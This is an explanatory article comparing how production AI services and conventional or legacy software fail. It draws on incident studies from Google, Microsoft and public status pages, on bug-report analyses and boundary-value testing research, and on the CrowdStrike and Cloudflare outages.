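# Do AI systems in production fail the way older software fails?

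## What is being compared, and what would count as a resemblance?

An AI system in production is a learned model together with the ordinary software that feeds it, runs it and acts on its output. Examples include customer-service chatbots, transcription services and coding assistants. People often claim that these systems break much as older programs do, at boundaries, under heavy load, and on inputs their builders did not anticipate. The claim matters because an organisation that accepts it will protect its AI systems with the methods it already has.

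Conventional software follows rules that people wrote. Legacy software is conventional software that an organisation still depends on although it is old, poorly documented or hard to change. A learned model's behaviour depends on its parameters, often billions of numbers, which a training procedure adjusts until the model's outputs fit a large body of examples. The best-known kind is now the large language model, which takes in text and produces more text one small piece at a time.

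### One transaction and one request

CICS is an IBM system that runs many small programs for businesses on a mainframe computer. IBM's *CICS programs, transactions and tasks* defines a transaction as an item of processing that a single request starts. IBM's *How a CICS transaction flows* gives an example in which a user at a terminal types the code ABCD. CICS looks up which program the code stands for, checks that the user is allowed to run it, loads it if it is not already in memory, and creates a task. The program sends back a menu. The user's choice goes to a second program, which reads the right file, and CICS formats the data for the screen. Many such tasks run at once, and while one waits for the disk, another uses the processor. If a program changes data, other programs cannot touch the affected records until that program reaches a commit point, which IBM's *How IMS protects data integrity*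 describes as the point where the changes become permanent.

One example on the AI side is an agent, an AI system that carries out a task over many steps by calling tools. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes OpenAI's coding agent. When a programmer asks it to add a diagram to a project's documentation, the harness (the software that supplies the model's instructions, memory and tools) builds a prompt and sends it to a server. The prompt contains standing instructions, a list of the tools the model may call, a note on which folders the agent may write to, and finally the programmer's request.

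Gordic's *Inside vLLM* describes how an open-source inference engine (the program that runs a model and returns its output) can handle a prompt. An API server accepts the prompt and converts it into tokens, which are whole numbers that stand for words or parts of words. A router then multiplies each engine copy's waiting requests by four, adds the requests already running, and sends the new request to the copy with the lowest total. The request joins a queue. At each step, a scheduler selects the requests that will run together as a batch and reserves memory for them. The model runs only after this. It scores every token that could come next, the engine draws one according to those scores, and the cycle repeats until the output reaches a length limit or a stop marker.

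The harness gets back either a message for the programmer or a request to run a tool. If it gets a request, it runs the tool, adds the result to the prompt and calls the model again, sometimes hundreds of times for one task. An operator can put an output check at the end. Stoica, Zaharia and colleagues (2024) describe such guardrails in *Specifications* as code that filters prompts and outputs. For the Chevrolet chatbot that agreed to sell a customer a car for one dollar, they suggest a rule that makes an offer valid only above a threshold price.

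| Stage | CICS transaction | Coding agent's request | Source of behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intake | Terminal control, authority check | Harness, API server | Written rules in both |
| Direction of work | Table of transaction codes | Router | Written rules in both |
| Waiting and scheduling | Task control | Queue, scheduler, memory manager | Written rules in both |
| Production of the answer | Application program | Model | Written rules in CICS, learned parameters in the agent |
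| Checking and return | Formatting, commit point | Output check, tool execution | Written rules in both, though some output checks are themselves models |

Most of the agent's column is conventional software. People wrote even the code that multiplies the parameters together, though not the values of the parameters. An AI system can therefore have any fault that a queue or a permission check can have. For example, Bolin reports that an early version of OpenAI's harness listed some of its tools in an inconsistent order, which prevented the server from reusing earlier computation.

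### Faults, failures and silence

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a failure as the event in which a delivered service departs from correct service. A fault is the cause, typically a defect in the system, and it can lie dormant until some input activates it. For example, a billing program that mishandles 29 February always contains the fault but fails only on that date. An error comes between the fault and the failure, and is a part of the system's internal state that has gone wrong. In the billing program, this would be a wrong date in memory, which causes no failure if nothing uses it.

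On this definition, a system delivers correct service when it does what it is for. A program can follow its written specification exactly and still fail because the specification was wrong, and people may notice the failure only from its consequences. Avižienis and colleagues therefore accept that people can disagree about whether some events are failures. Such disagreements arise easily over a chatbot's answers.

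A silent failure is wrong or degraded output that arrives with no error signal. Avižienis and colleagues call wrong service without a warning an "unsignaled failure" and use "silent failure" for a system that delivers nothing. Stoica and colleagues list the case of an Air Canada chatbot that gave a customer wrong information about a refund, which the airline eventually had to honour. Monitoring that counts crashes and slow replies would probably have recorded the conversation as normal. Older software can fail silently too. For example, a payroll program that still uses last year's tax rate can print payslips with the wrong deductions and give no error.

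### Boundaries, load and unfamiliar inputs

People use "boundary" to mean either an input boundary or an interface. An input boundary is the edge of the range of sizes, values or states that a system's designers meant it to handle. Examples are the largest number a form field accepts and a language model's context window, which is the most tokens it can use in a single call. An interface is a place where one component hands data or control to another, as the harness does when it sends the prompt to the model.

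One incident can involve both an input boundary and an interface. An agent that makes hundreds of tool calls may fill its context window, so OpenAI's harness replaces the conversation with a shorter version once the conversation passes a length threshold. The long conversation is close to an input boundary, and the shorter version crosses an interface. If the shorter version omits a detail that matters, the agent continues the task without it.

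Load is the amount of work arriving, relative to what the system can finish in time. The operational profile is how often each kind of input occurs in actual use. A fault that only rare inputs activate can stay hidden for years, until a new group of customers makes those inputs common. An out-of-distribution input is one unlike the examples in a model's training data, such as a noisy phone call for a speech model trained on broadcasts. It need not be near an input boundary, because a recording of permitted length and format can still be unlike the training data.

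### Written rules and fitted models

If a shopper clicks "buy" and the item does not land in the cart, the program has a bug, because somebody can state in advance what should happen. This example comes from O'Reilly's *Machine learning requires a fundamentally different deployment approach*. Kästner (2025), in *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a textbook on machine learning in production, compares two functions. One computes tax deductions, and its description cites the part of the US tax code that governs the calculation. The other takes an audio file, and its description reads that it returns the text spoken in the file, followed by a row of question marks. The description does not specify how to treat a mumbled word or how many wrong words make a transcript unacceptable. Kästner observes that developers use machine learning precisely because they do not know how to specify such functions.

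Stoica and colleagues divide a specification into two parts. The statement specification describes what the task should accomplish, and the solution specification describes how to check that an output accomplishes it. For the task "solve x³ − x = 0", the equation serves as both, since anyone can substitute 0, 1 or −1 and see that it holds. For "answer this customer's question about refunds", the statement is imprecise, and checking the answer may require a person who knows the policy. A specification can also be partial. For example, the software running a model can force output into a fixed format by ruling out, at each step, every token that the format forbids, which guarantees the syntax but doesn't constrain the meaning.

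Developers judge a model by its average performance on test examples and expect some wrong answers. Finding the cause of one wrong answer is hard, even with access to every parameter.

Nondeterminism is separate from the lack of a specification. Engines usually draw tokens at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers. An operator can remove this source of variation by setting the engine to take the top-scoring token every time, but the model still has no specification.

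The contrast with legacy software is weaker than the tax example suggests. Comprehensive specifications are rare in ordinary software too, as Kästner points out, and engineers have long built safe systems out of unreliable parts. Avižienis and colleagues warn that bought-in components may come with incomplete or incorrect specifications, a problem they consider especially serious with legacy components. The owner of a forty-year-old program may have no better statement of what it should do than the owner of a chatbot. But the program consists of rules that somebody wrote, so a patient engineer with the source code can trace a wrong figure back to a particular line.

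### The four-part test

"AI fails like legacy software" is really several claims, and some of them could be true while others are false. The four-part test takes them separately:

- **Trigger:** does the same condition set off the failure?
- **Mechanism:** does that condition lead to wrong service, or none, by the same steps?
- **Symptom:** do users and operators see the same thing?
- **Remedy:** does the same change end the failure or prevent the next one?

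A hypothetical insurer keeps a file that stores dates as day/month. One night, a supplier's update switches the dates to month/day. An old billing program and an AI system that writes reminder letters both read the file.

The two failures have the same trigger but different mechanisms. The billing program has a rule that treats the second number as the month. On 221 of the 365 dates in a year, that number is now above 12, so the program stops with an error. On 132 dates it accepts a wrong date, and on the remaining 12, such as 5 May, the order makes no difference. The language model has no such rule. Its output for "03/04" depends on patterns from its training data and on the rest of the prompt, and it may well get "03/25" right, since only one reading is possible.

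The symptoms overlap in that both systems send out wrong dates with no warning. But the billing program also produces a stream of errors, and an engineer who looks into those will soon find the silent cases, while the AI system goes on producing fluent letters. A check at the interface that rejects any date not in an agreed, unambiguous format protects both systems. Fixing how each system reads dates is less similar. The engineer can change one rule in the billing program and test it on all 365 dates. The team behind the letters can add a line about dates to the prompt, but then has to check a sample of letters to find out how often the line works.

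### Two positions

Kästner reports that software engineers disagree over whether machine learning fundamentally changes their work or mainly requires them to rigorously apply practices they already teach. Among people who run AI services, the disagreement has become about whether these systems fail the way older software does.

Vardhan (2026), in *Why Most AI Failures Are Systems Failures, Not Model Failures*, argues that teams blame the model too quickly and that most failures start in the layers around it. Examples include a data format change that silently breaks the model's inputs, a router that sends requests to the wrong model version, and a badly configured canary release (in which a change first goes to a small share of traffic). Vardhan therefore recommends treating an AI deployment as a distributed system, with the same rigour that engineers apply to any large service. Pandruju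 (2026) took up the same theme later that month in *AI Doesn't Break Where You Think*.

Vardhan appeals to post-incident analyses across the industry but cites none and gives no figures. Papasian and Underwood (2020) provide better support in *How ML Breaks*. They sorted the outages of one large Google pipeline and found that most were not centred on machine learning. Slides from a 2021 reliability engineering conference, published by USENIX, also attribute failures to bad rollouts, overload and unexpected interactions between systems.

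Whether AI failures resemble older software failures depends a good deal on how one classifies them. When late data degrades a model's predictions, Vardhan classifies this as a systems failure because the fault lies in the pipeline. But the predictions go wrong inside the model, which keeps making them from stale inputs. An engineer who knows where the fault lay knows something about what triggered the failure, but much less about its symptoms.

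*Unsolved Problems in MLOps* (Murphy and Underwood, 2025), published in the magazine *ACM Queue*, is the fullest statement of the other position. It covers the work of building, running and monitoring models. Murphy and Underwood start from the facts that machine-learning systems are not deterministic, whereas conventional systems are, at least ostensibly, and that data drives the behaviour of a learned system as much as code or configuration does. They then go through the routine jobs of an operations team and find problems in each.

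To check that a conventional service is healthy, an operator sends a fixed query and compares the reply with the expected one. If the query is "How many legs do humans have?" and the expected reply is "Two", a better model that mentions amputees will appear to be faulty. A canary release depends on a stable baseline, but a model's behaviour varies with its users and so with time, and several models in service at once can influence one another. Alerts need thresholds, and even a threshold for slowness is hard to set when one request is a short question and the next asks for a summary of hundreds of pages. Repair is the hardest problem, because the usual fix for a conventional service is a new build of the program. Murphy and Underwood think the program that serves a model is such a thin layer that rebuilding it usually achieves nothing, while a new model can cost millions of dollars and take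 months.

The point about the thin layer looks overstated for current language models. Gordic describes routers, queues and memory managers, any of which can have a bug that an ordinary software release would fix. Murphy and Underwood concede that alerts for a service that is completely down remain useful, and that network trouble during training has known, if costly, solutions. They would also settle for better patches to present methods if nobody finds a new paradigm.

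Two publications from NIST, the US standards institute, tend to support the same view. Its 2023 framework for AI risk lists difficulty deciding what to test among the risks that are new or greater with AI. After three workshops and a review of 87 papers, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* that existing monitoring tools cover only a small part of what advanced AI systems need. This is largely expert opinion about gaps in practice, and it does not measure how often those gaps cause failures.

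Todd Underwood, who leads reliability at Anthropic, co-wrote both the Google outage study and the *Queue* article, which are compatible because they address different questions. Papasian and Underwood asked what had caused one pipeline's outages. Murphy and Underwood ask whether operators can detect and repair bad answers, and a bad answer that nobody detects may never appear in a record of outages.

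## What do incident records show about where AI services break?

Several research teams have used companies' incident records from large online services to work out what broke, why, and how engineers repaired it. Papasian and Underwood studied almost 15 years of outages in one of Google's largest and oldest machine-learning pipelines, a chain of programs that collects data, trains models on it and puts them into service. They sorted the outages by whether machine learning was central to the problem and, separately, by whether the problem arose because many computers had to coordinate their work.

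Huyen (2022), in *Lecture 10. Data Distribution Shifts and Monitoring*, reports that 60 of 96 failures had causes not directly related to machine learning, such as a scheduler making a mistake or a program joining data from several sources incorrectly. That would leave 37.5% for machine learning. McGlohon, in *Demystifying ML in Production*, gives different figures for the same study, with 30% of outages inherent to machine learning and 40% to distributed systems. The figures for machine learning differ perhaps because "inherent" is a stricter test than "directly related". On either account, machine learning had a part in roughly a third of the outages.

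An incorrect join, like the late data in Vardhan's example, is an ordinary fault that may show up only as worse predictions. Without safeguards, McGlohon writes, an outage looks like this from outside: new models stop arriving or bad ones go into service, predictions get worse, and eventually users lose trust. The servers may keep answering every request while this happens.

In *SRE for ML*, a talk on keeping machine-learning services reliable, Underwood (2021) called the platform "(Almost) Just another distributed system". Underwood observed that once a model is stable, its quality problems often come from stalled pipelines, scarce resources or wrong settings. Underwood considered it unsolved whether the model's developers or the reliability engineers should deal with these problems.

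### Microsoft's generative AI services

The Google pipeline predates today's language-model services. The largest study of those services is *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025). It covers hundreds of thousands of incidents involving generative AI, recorded in Microsoft's internal incident database from June 2020 to February 2024. Some of these come from Azure OpenAI, through which Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models. The study compares the generative AI incidents with an equal number from Microsoft's other cloud services over the same period.

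To study symptoms and causes, they read a smaller set by hand, limited to high-severity incidents with a detailed root-cause analysis. Company policy kept them from publishing the size of this set. Two researchers labelled the incidents independently. Their agreement was between 0.89 and 0.93 on Cohen's kappa, which allows for agreement by chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. However, they labelled in several rounds and reported the round with the best agreement, so these figures somewhat overstate how well they agreed.

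About half of the severe incidents (49.8%) involved degraded performance, meaning slow or failing calls. Another 35.7% were failures to deploy something, such as computing resources or a customer's fine-tuned model. In the remaining 14.5%, which Chen and colleagues call invalid inference, the service returned a bad result but no error. This category includes malfunctions of the filters that screen prompts and answers. Poor answers alone account for 10.7% of the incidents.

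The causes look like those of any large service:

| Root cause | Share of severe incidents |
|---|---|
| Infrastructure, such as worn-out processors or network trouble | 27.2% |
| Configuration | 24.5% |
| Code bugs | 21.5% |
| Incorrect use by customers | 14.1% |
| Operators' errors | 12.7% |

The table has no row for defects in what a model has learned. This may be because such defects caused few or no incidents, or because of how the incidents were categorized. Chen and colleagues mention cases in which a customer's "wrong usage" led the model to return unexpected content, and engineers advised the customer to change the prompt. Another researcher might have classified these cases as model defects.

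The code bugs in the generative AI services resemble those in an earlier study of conventional services at the same company. *What Bugs Cause Production Cloud Incidents?* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2019) examined severe incidents in Azure over six months of 2018. Of the incidents caused by bugs, roughly a fifth came from components that made conflicting assumptions about data format, and nearly a third from poor detection or handling of faults in other components. In the generative AI services, just under a third of the bug-related incidents involved data that did not meet the model's requirements. In one case, an upload program accepted a malformed dataset and passed it to the service behind it. A similar share involved mishandled errors. For example, one program ignored an error during deployment, so an invalid model kept serving requests.

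Generative AI incidents differed from those in other services more in how they were handled than in what caused them. Chen and colleagues measured the time to mitigate, or how long engineers took to end the harm to users, in units that conceal the actual hours. The average was 1.12 units for generative AI and 0.65 for other services, or about 70% longer. Mitigation took longer for generative AI with every type of fix. People, rather than automatic monitors, reported 38.3% of the generative AI incidents and 13.7% of the others. Automatic alarms were false 11.0% of the time for generative AI and 3.8% of the time for other services.

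Failures in the generative AI services may have been harder to detect and repair because the services were new, rather than because they used AI. Of these services, 45.9% were still in development or preview, and many of their monitors were adapted from other services. Their monitoring was also less varied, with 25.9 distinct monitors per 100 monitor-reported incidents, against 74.4 for the other services. A young conventional service might have similar trouble, and only a comparison with conventional services of the same age could separate the two explanations.

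Engineers used much the same kinds of fix in both groups, but the other services relied much more on improvised fixes, such as limiting one customer's request rate. These ended 54.7% of their incidents, compared with 22.4% for generative AI. Of the generative AI incidents, 19.7% resolved on their own. Engineers went back to an earlier version in 15.2%, changed settings in 13.0%, and added or restarted machines or moved traffic in 12.1%. They changed code in only 7.6%, although bugs had caused 21.5%, because a code change takes longer to write, test and release. Customers or partners fixed the remaining 10.0%.

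Retraining a model is not among the fixes. This is some evidence against Murphy and Underwood's view that rebuilding the program around a model usually achieves nothing. The evidence is fairly weak because they were concerned with bad answers, and most of these incidents were slow calls, failing calls or failed deployments.

### Severe inference failures in 2025

In *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services*, Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu (2025) examined all 156 high-severity incidents from April to June 2025 on a Microsoft platform that runs language, vision and speech models. Five engineers labelled about 31 incidents each, giving every incident one root cause. A second labelling of 31 randomly chosen incidents agreed with the first about 90% of the time, with a kappa of 0.89.

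The inference engine was the source of 94 of the severe incidents, or 60%. Infrastructure accounted for 31, model configuration for 25 and operations for six. About 40% of the engine failures were timeouts, and in another 29% the engine ran out of a resource such as memory. Together, these two groups make up about 42% of all the severe incidents. Most of the configuration failures involved missing or incorrect headers, which are labels sent with a request to describe it.

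The 60% figure is a reasonable guide to where engineers saw the failure, but a poorer guide to what set it off. A timeout is as much a symptom as a cause, because a reply might take too long due to a long request, a shortage of memory or a surge of traffic. And when an incident had several contributing factors, the engineers classified it by whichever came first in its written summary.

Some of these failures resemble those of a slow database. In one pattern, the front-end server timed out and returned an error, although the server behind it later completed the request. Engineers began sending output as the model produced it, which kept the connection active. For one customer, the share of requests that ended in this error fell from 2.72% in February 2025 to 0.47% in March. Ranganathan and colleagues present the link between the change and the drop as an association, but they checked that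 no other fix or added capacity overlapped with the change.

Nearly half of the incidents (75) needed no action beyond watching. Engineers applied an urgent code or configuration change in 44, added capacity in 15, restarted machines in 14 and redirected traffic in seven. Automatic alerts caught 74% of the incidents before customers reported them. The 26% that monitors missed lies between the 38.3% and 13.7% in the earlier Microsoft study, but the comparison does not show progress because the earlier percentages cover incidents of every severity.

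### Outages the public can see

Both Microsoft studies depend on data that outsiders cannot check. *An Empirical Characterization of Outages and Incidents in Public Services* (Chu, Talluri and colleagues, 2025) instead uses every outage and incident report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Character.AI had posted on their status pages up to the end of August 2024. The dataset includes more than 500 incident reports on eight services, and both the data and code are public.

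The median time to resolve an incident was around an hour for most of the services, and each provider resolved over 90% of its incidents within ten hours. OpenAI and Anthropic had more incidents on weekdays than at weekends, and incidents at all three providers peaked between 8:00 and 16:00 Pacific time. Chu and colleagues link this pattern to when people use the services for work. Heavier use could produce it, but so could software changes, since engineers release most of them during working hours, and the timing alone cannot show which is responsible. Either explanation would also apply to a conventional web service.

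On 10 April 2024, ChatGPT users began reporting problems at about 17:30. OpenAI started investigating at 17:56 and identified the cause at 20:39. It had a fix in place ten minutes later and declared the incident over at 20:56. Diagnosis took up nearly all of the three-hour response. This was unusual, since ChatGPT investigations took 0.65 hours on average and repairs took 1.64 hours.

The status pages rarely give the cause of a failure. Only 6.15% of the reports included a postmortem, and Anthropic published none for its API. The study therefore provides good evidence about the timing and duration of failures but little about their causes.

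Public records of older services have the same weakness, but there are more of them. Gunawi, Hao and colleagues (2016), in *Why Does the Cloud Stop Computing?*, used news reports and public postmortems to study 597 outages at 32 internet services from 2009 to 2015. Where they could establish a cause, the most common were upgrades, network failures and bugs, at around 15% each, followed by wrong settings and overload. All of these causes also appear in the Microsoft studies. The percentages are not comparable, because Gunawi and colleagues counted upgrades separately, while Chen and colleagues would put a bad upgrade under code or configuration. But most of the causes of severe generative AI incidents a decade later were already known causes of cloud outages in 2015.

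### Bugs that developers report

The claim that AI failures are fundamentally different appears more often in studies of bug reports. In *Why Does the LLM Stop Computing*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied failures reported by people who run or adapt open models on their own machines. They started with 5,302 issues that users filed about the DeepSeek, Llama and Qwen models on GitHub, a site for sharing code. They then used a keyword search and two rounds of reading to narrow these to 705 confirmed failures up to April 2025. Two people labelled each failure, and their agreement, measured by kappa, was above 0.92.

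Crashes made up 61.1% of the failures and incorrect functionality 33.9%. Poor performance accounted for only 2.3%, compared with 49.8% for degraded performance at Microsoft. Someone who runs a model on their own machine shares it with few other users, so overload should be rare. How AI systems appear to fail therefore depends heavily on who reports the failures.

Yu and colleagues write that the 239 cases of incorrect functionality "differ fundamentally" from traditional bugs, since the program keeps running and its output is incoherent, repetitive or wrong. Their breakdown of causes supports only the narrower claim that the symptoms differ, because most of the causes also occur in older software. Of the 239 cases, 69 came from the surrounding environment, mostly incompatible software libraries, and 70 from users' settings or coding mistakes. Another 63 came from defects in program code,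 mostly in the code that converts text to tokens and back. The last 37 involved damaged files or numerical problems, often because someone had stored the model's parameters at lower precision to save memory.

Under the four-part test, the symptom is new, but the remedy is often the same as for older software. If an incompatible library has garbled a model's output, installing the right version should fix it. The mechanism is partly new, because a conventional program often stops when it receives malformed data, whereas a language model can turn almost any sequence of tokens into more text.

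Bugs in AI agents follow a similar pattern. Islam, Ayon and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Fail*, analysed 1,268 bugs from GitHub, the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow and the forums of Hugging Face, a company that hosts models. Of the Stack Overflow bugs, 60.6% caused a crash and 16.6% caused incorrect output. For the GitHub bugs, the figures were 47.0% and 14.9%.

Islam and colleagues list five types of bug as unique to agents. One is the parsing bug, in which a program cannot read the model's output because its format is unexpected. The five types make up about 20% of the Stack Overflow bugs and 14% of the GitHub ones. These shares may overstate how many bugs are unique to agents, because one of the five types is the reference bug, in which a developer refers to a library module that has moved or no longer exists. Programmers have had that problem for as long as there have been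 libraries. Misuse of a programming interface, which also occurs in other software, caused 14.5% of the Stack Overflow bugs and 11.6% of the GitHub ones. Both rates fall between two earlier figures that Islam and colleagues cite, 17.05% for open-source C programs and 9.78% for deep learning compilers.

In *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI*, Shah, Morovati and colleagues (2026) argue most strongly that AI systems fail differently from older software. They say agentic systems "differ fundamentally" from traditional software because failures can also arise from how an agent plans, the state it maintains and how it interacts with its surroundings. They sampled 385 faults from 13,602 issues and code changes in 40 software projects. The two leading causes were mismatched data formats, at 28.0%, and dependency drift, at 21.9%, which occurs when a library that a program relies on changes.

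Both causes would be familiar to an engineer who had worked on older cloud services. But a format mismatch between two conventional programs usually occurs on every call, while a model may return the right format in most calls and leave out a required field in a few, so a test that passes today may fail tomorrow. The sample also leans towards ordinary code, because 234 of the 385 faults came from frameworks, the software that developers use to build agents, and only 37 from finished applications.

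Both these studies and older ones found problems with error handling. In *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures*, Yuan, Luo and colleagues (2014) studied 198 user-reported failures in five distributed data systems. In 92% of the catastrophic failures, the software had explicitly signalled a non-fatal error and then handled it badly. Shah and colleagues found that weak error handling and poor logging often hid the cause of an agent's failure, which made simple mistakes hard to diagnose.

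### What the records leave out

Across all these studies, most recorded failures have conventional causes. Vardhan and others infer that most AI failures, recorded or not, have conventional causes. This inference is justified only if wrong answers are about as likely to be recorded as broken service, and there are good reasons to doubt that they are.

Chen and colleagues describe a monitor that opens an incident when more than 4% of a service's calls fail within an hour. It counts a call that returns a confident but false answer as a success. The status pages have a similar limit, since Chu and colleagues define an outage as time when a service is unavailable. The limit is clearest in the set of 156 inference incidents, which Ranganathan and colleagues break down by HTTP error code, the number a web server returns to report that a request has failed. The counts for the six codes add up to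 156, so every incident came with an error signal and the sample contains no purely silent failures. The sample does include some wrong output. For instance, speech models under heavy load occasionally produced malformed sequences, but these showed up as errors because they broke the program that read them.

The share of wrong output varies a great deal with the way each sample came about:

| Study | What brings a failure into the sample | Share with wrong output |
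|---|---|---|
| Ranganathan and colleagues | A severe incident with an HTTP error code | About 3% |
| Chen and colleagues | A severe incident with a detailed root-cause analysis | 14.5% |
| Islam and colleagues | A developer's question, issue or code fix | 14.9% to 16.6% |
| Yu and colleagues | A user's complaint that researchers could confirm | 33.9% |

The lowest figure comes from the sample that relied most on error codes, and the highest from one that began with users' complaints. Reporting may therefore explain the spread, but the table does not prove this because the samples also differ in other ways.

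Bug studies also leave out some reports. Shah and colleagues removed reports that nobody could reproduce, treating them as noise. This is sensible for conventional software, where an irreproducible report is often a mistake, but it can discard real failures of a model that draws its output at random, because the model may answer correctly when a developer tries the same prompt again. When Shah and colleagues showed their categories to 145 practitioners, 83.8% said the categories covered the faults they had encountered. Practitioners suggested additions, including semantic failures, in which the output's meaning is wrong.

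Suppose broken service is *r* times more likely than a wrong answer to enter a record. The true odds that a failure is a wrong answer are then *r* times the odds in the record. In Chen and colleagues' sample, 14.5% of severe incidents involved invalid output, or odds of about 0.17 to 1. The true share would be 14.5% if *r* is 1, 25% if *r* is 2, and 63% if *r* is 10. None of these studies measures *r*, so wrong answers could be a small part of the problem or most of it.

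Even this calculation assumes that wrong answers can be counted as incidents, which have a beginning and an end. Huyen gives the example of a translation service that its operators expect to be right 99% of the time. One bad translation is within that allowance, not a system failure. If accuracy suddenly falls to 90%, there is an incident, provided someone is measuring accuracy. But if accuracy was 90% from the first day, no one may ever open a ticket.

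Conventional software also produces wrong answers that nobody records, as with the payroll program that uses last year's tax rate, but *r* is probably larger for AI. A payroll clerk can check a deduction against the tax table, while checking a translation requires someone who knows both languages. Chen and colleagues report that users often identify invalid inference before monitors do, and Underwood (2021) warned that many incidents are "detected first in public" because model quality is hard to monitor. The large share of incidents that people reported at Microsoft also suggests that *r* is larger for AI, although the share may be large partly because the services are new.

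The bias weakens much less the more modest conclusion that when an AI service slows down, returns errors or stops, the cause is usually one that engineers have met before, and their existing remedies usually apply. Counting unrecorded wrong answers would not change that conclusion, because they are a different kind of event, but it would change any estimate of how often AI services fail overall and how many failures conventional methods could prevent. To make such an estimate, an operator would have to take a random sample of ordinary replies, including those nobody complained about, and pay people who know the right answers to check them.

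## How do programs and models fail at the edges of their permitted inputs?

Incident records usually identify the component that broke, but to prevent the next failure, an engineer also needs to know which inputs will cause it. In conventional software, the first place to look is the edge of a permitted range. Suppose a rail company offers a discount from age 65, but a programmer writes the rule as "over 65". The program charges the right fare at every age except 65, when it charges full price and gives no error.

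A tester who expects this kind of mistake tries 64, 65 and 66. A correct program gives the discount at 65 and 66 but not at 64, so the faulty program fails the test at 65. The test at 64 catches a rule that starts a year early, and the test at 66 catches one that the programmer wrote as "equal to 65".

Faults are also common at the limits of storage, even in programs that handle ordinary values correctly. If a program keeps 20 values in an array (a numbered row of memory slots) and tries to read a 21st, it gets whatever is next in memory, or it crashes. The largest signed 16-bit integer is 32,767, and on many systems adding 1 to it gives −32,768, an error called overflow.

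### Boundary-value testing

In boundary-value testing, a tester divides the possible inputs into groups that the program should treat alike and then tests on both sides of each border between groups. *Automated Black-Box Boundary Value Detection* (Dobslaw, Feldt and Gomes de Oliveira Neto, 2022) traces the method to the 1970s and to the intuition that developers make mistakes where the program should start treating inputs differently. There is no set procedure for finding the borders, so the tester has to work them out from the specification, if there is one.

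Reid's thesis *Software Component Testing* measured boundary-value testing on real faults in an aircraft system of about 20,000 lines of code. For each fault, Reid considered every input that would reveal it and every input that a testing technique permits, then calculated the probability that a tester using the technique would catch the fault. The mean probability was 0.79 for boundary-value testing and 0.33 for equivalence partitioning, which takes a value from anywhere inside each group of inputs. Eight random tests per module did as well as equivalence partitioning. Random testing would have needed about 50,000 tests per module to match boundary-value testing, which averaged fewer than 14, because random tests rarely land on an edge. If a fault shows at only one value of a 16-bit number, 50,000 random tests have about a 53% chance of including it.

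Hamlet and Taylor (1990), in *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence*, found that dividing inputs into groups for testing had little value compared with random sampling. Reid's figures are consistent with that finding for tests from the middle of each group, but suggest that the edge values provide most of the benefit of dividing up the inputs, at least in this one system.

Dobslaw and colleagues automate the search for borders, which is useful for legacy software that has no specification. They run the program on two inputs and divide the distance between the outputs by the distance between the inputs. If the output distance in the fare program is 1 when the fares differ and 0 when they are the same, ages 30 and 31 score 0, ages 60 and 70 score 0.1, and ages 65 and 66 score 1. The high score reveals a border between 65 and 66, and anyone who knows the company's policy can see that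 the border is in the wrong place.

### How many conditions a failure needs

Some programs fail only when several inputs take particular values together. A device with 20 settings of ten values each has 10²⁰ possible combinations, far too many to test. In *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004) analysed 329 error reports from a NASA system for scientific data and compared them with earlier studies of other software. No failure in any of the systems took more than six conditions to trigger, and most took only one or two.

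Tests of every pair of settings would have detected 97% of the flaws in the 109 medical device recalls that came with enough detail to analyse. *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement* (Kuhn, 2012) describes a device that failed only when its altitude adjustment was 0 metres and its flow was below 2.2 litres per minute. A tester who tried each setting separately would have missed this failure.

The finding greatly reduces the number of tests needed. Each test of the 20-setting device covers one combination of values for each of the 4,845 groups of four settings, so about 20,000 tests can cover every combination for every group. According to NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, several studies have found that tests of four-way to six-way combinations detected every fault that exhaustive testing did.

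The method works best when each setting has a few distinct values. Testers have to divide a continuous input such as temperature into ranges, so they again face the problem of finding the boundaries. Kuhn and colleagues also warn that the method may work less well for software that depends on the order of events. The counts cover only failures that somebody noticed and explained. The medical study left out 233 of its 342 recalls for lack of detail, and failures that depend on many conditions may be harder to explain.

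### CrowdStrike and Cloudflare

Two of the largest recent outages began with an out-of-range count. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) covers the first, which involved Falcon, a security program that runs in the core of Windows and receives frequent updates describing suspicious behaviour. These updates consist of rules that engineers write and are separate from Falcon's learned models.

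On 19 July 2024, a CrowdStrike update sent more than 8 million computers into reboot loops, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*. A definitions file listed 21 input fields for one type of rule, but the code on customers' machines supplied only 20 values. This did no harm for months because every rule of that type had a wildcard in the last field. A wildcard matches anything, so the program never looked for the missing value. The update included a rule with a real condition in field 21, which made the program read past the end of its array and crash Windows.

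In Kuhn and colleagues' terms, a single condition was enough to trigger this failure. One test with a non-wildcard criterion in the last field would have exposed it, but the automated tests all had a wildcard there. The program that validated new rules didn't catch the problem either, because it was also written to expect 21 inputs. CrowdStrike has since added a check on the number of fields when it builds the software and another before the program reads the array. It now tests every field with a non-wildcard criterion and releases new rules in stages.

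The second outage involved an AI component. Cloudflare's network sits between many websites and their visitors, and one of its machine-learning models scores each request for how likely it is to come from a bot. The model needs a file that lists its features, the traits of a request that it uses for scoring. A database query rebuilds this file every five minutes. Prince (2025) explains in *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025* that a change to database permissions made the query return duplicate rows. The model normally used about 60 features, and the software had reserved memory for 200, but the duplicates pushed the new file over that limit.

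Cloudflare was running two versions of the program that handles traffic. The newer version crashed, and visitors saw error pages. The older version gave no error but assigned every request a bot score of zero, so customers who blocked suspected bots would have turned away many real people. At first the network repeatedly recovered and failed again, because only some database servers had the new permissions and good files alternated with bad ones. Engineers initially suspected an attack. They later restored an earlier file, and most traffic recovered about three hours after the outage began.

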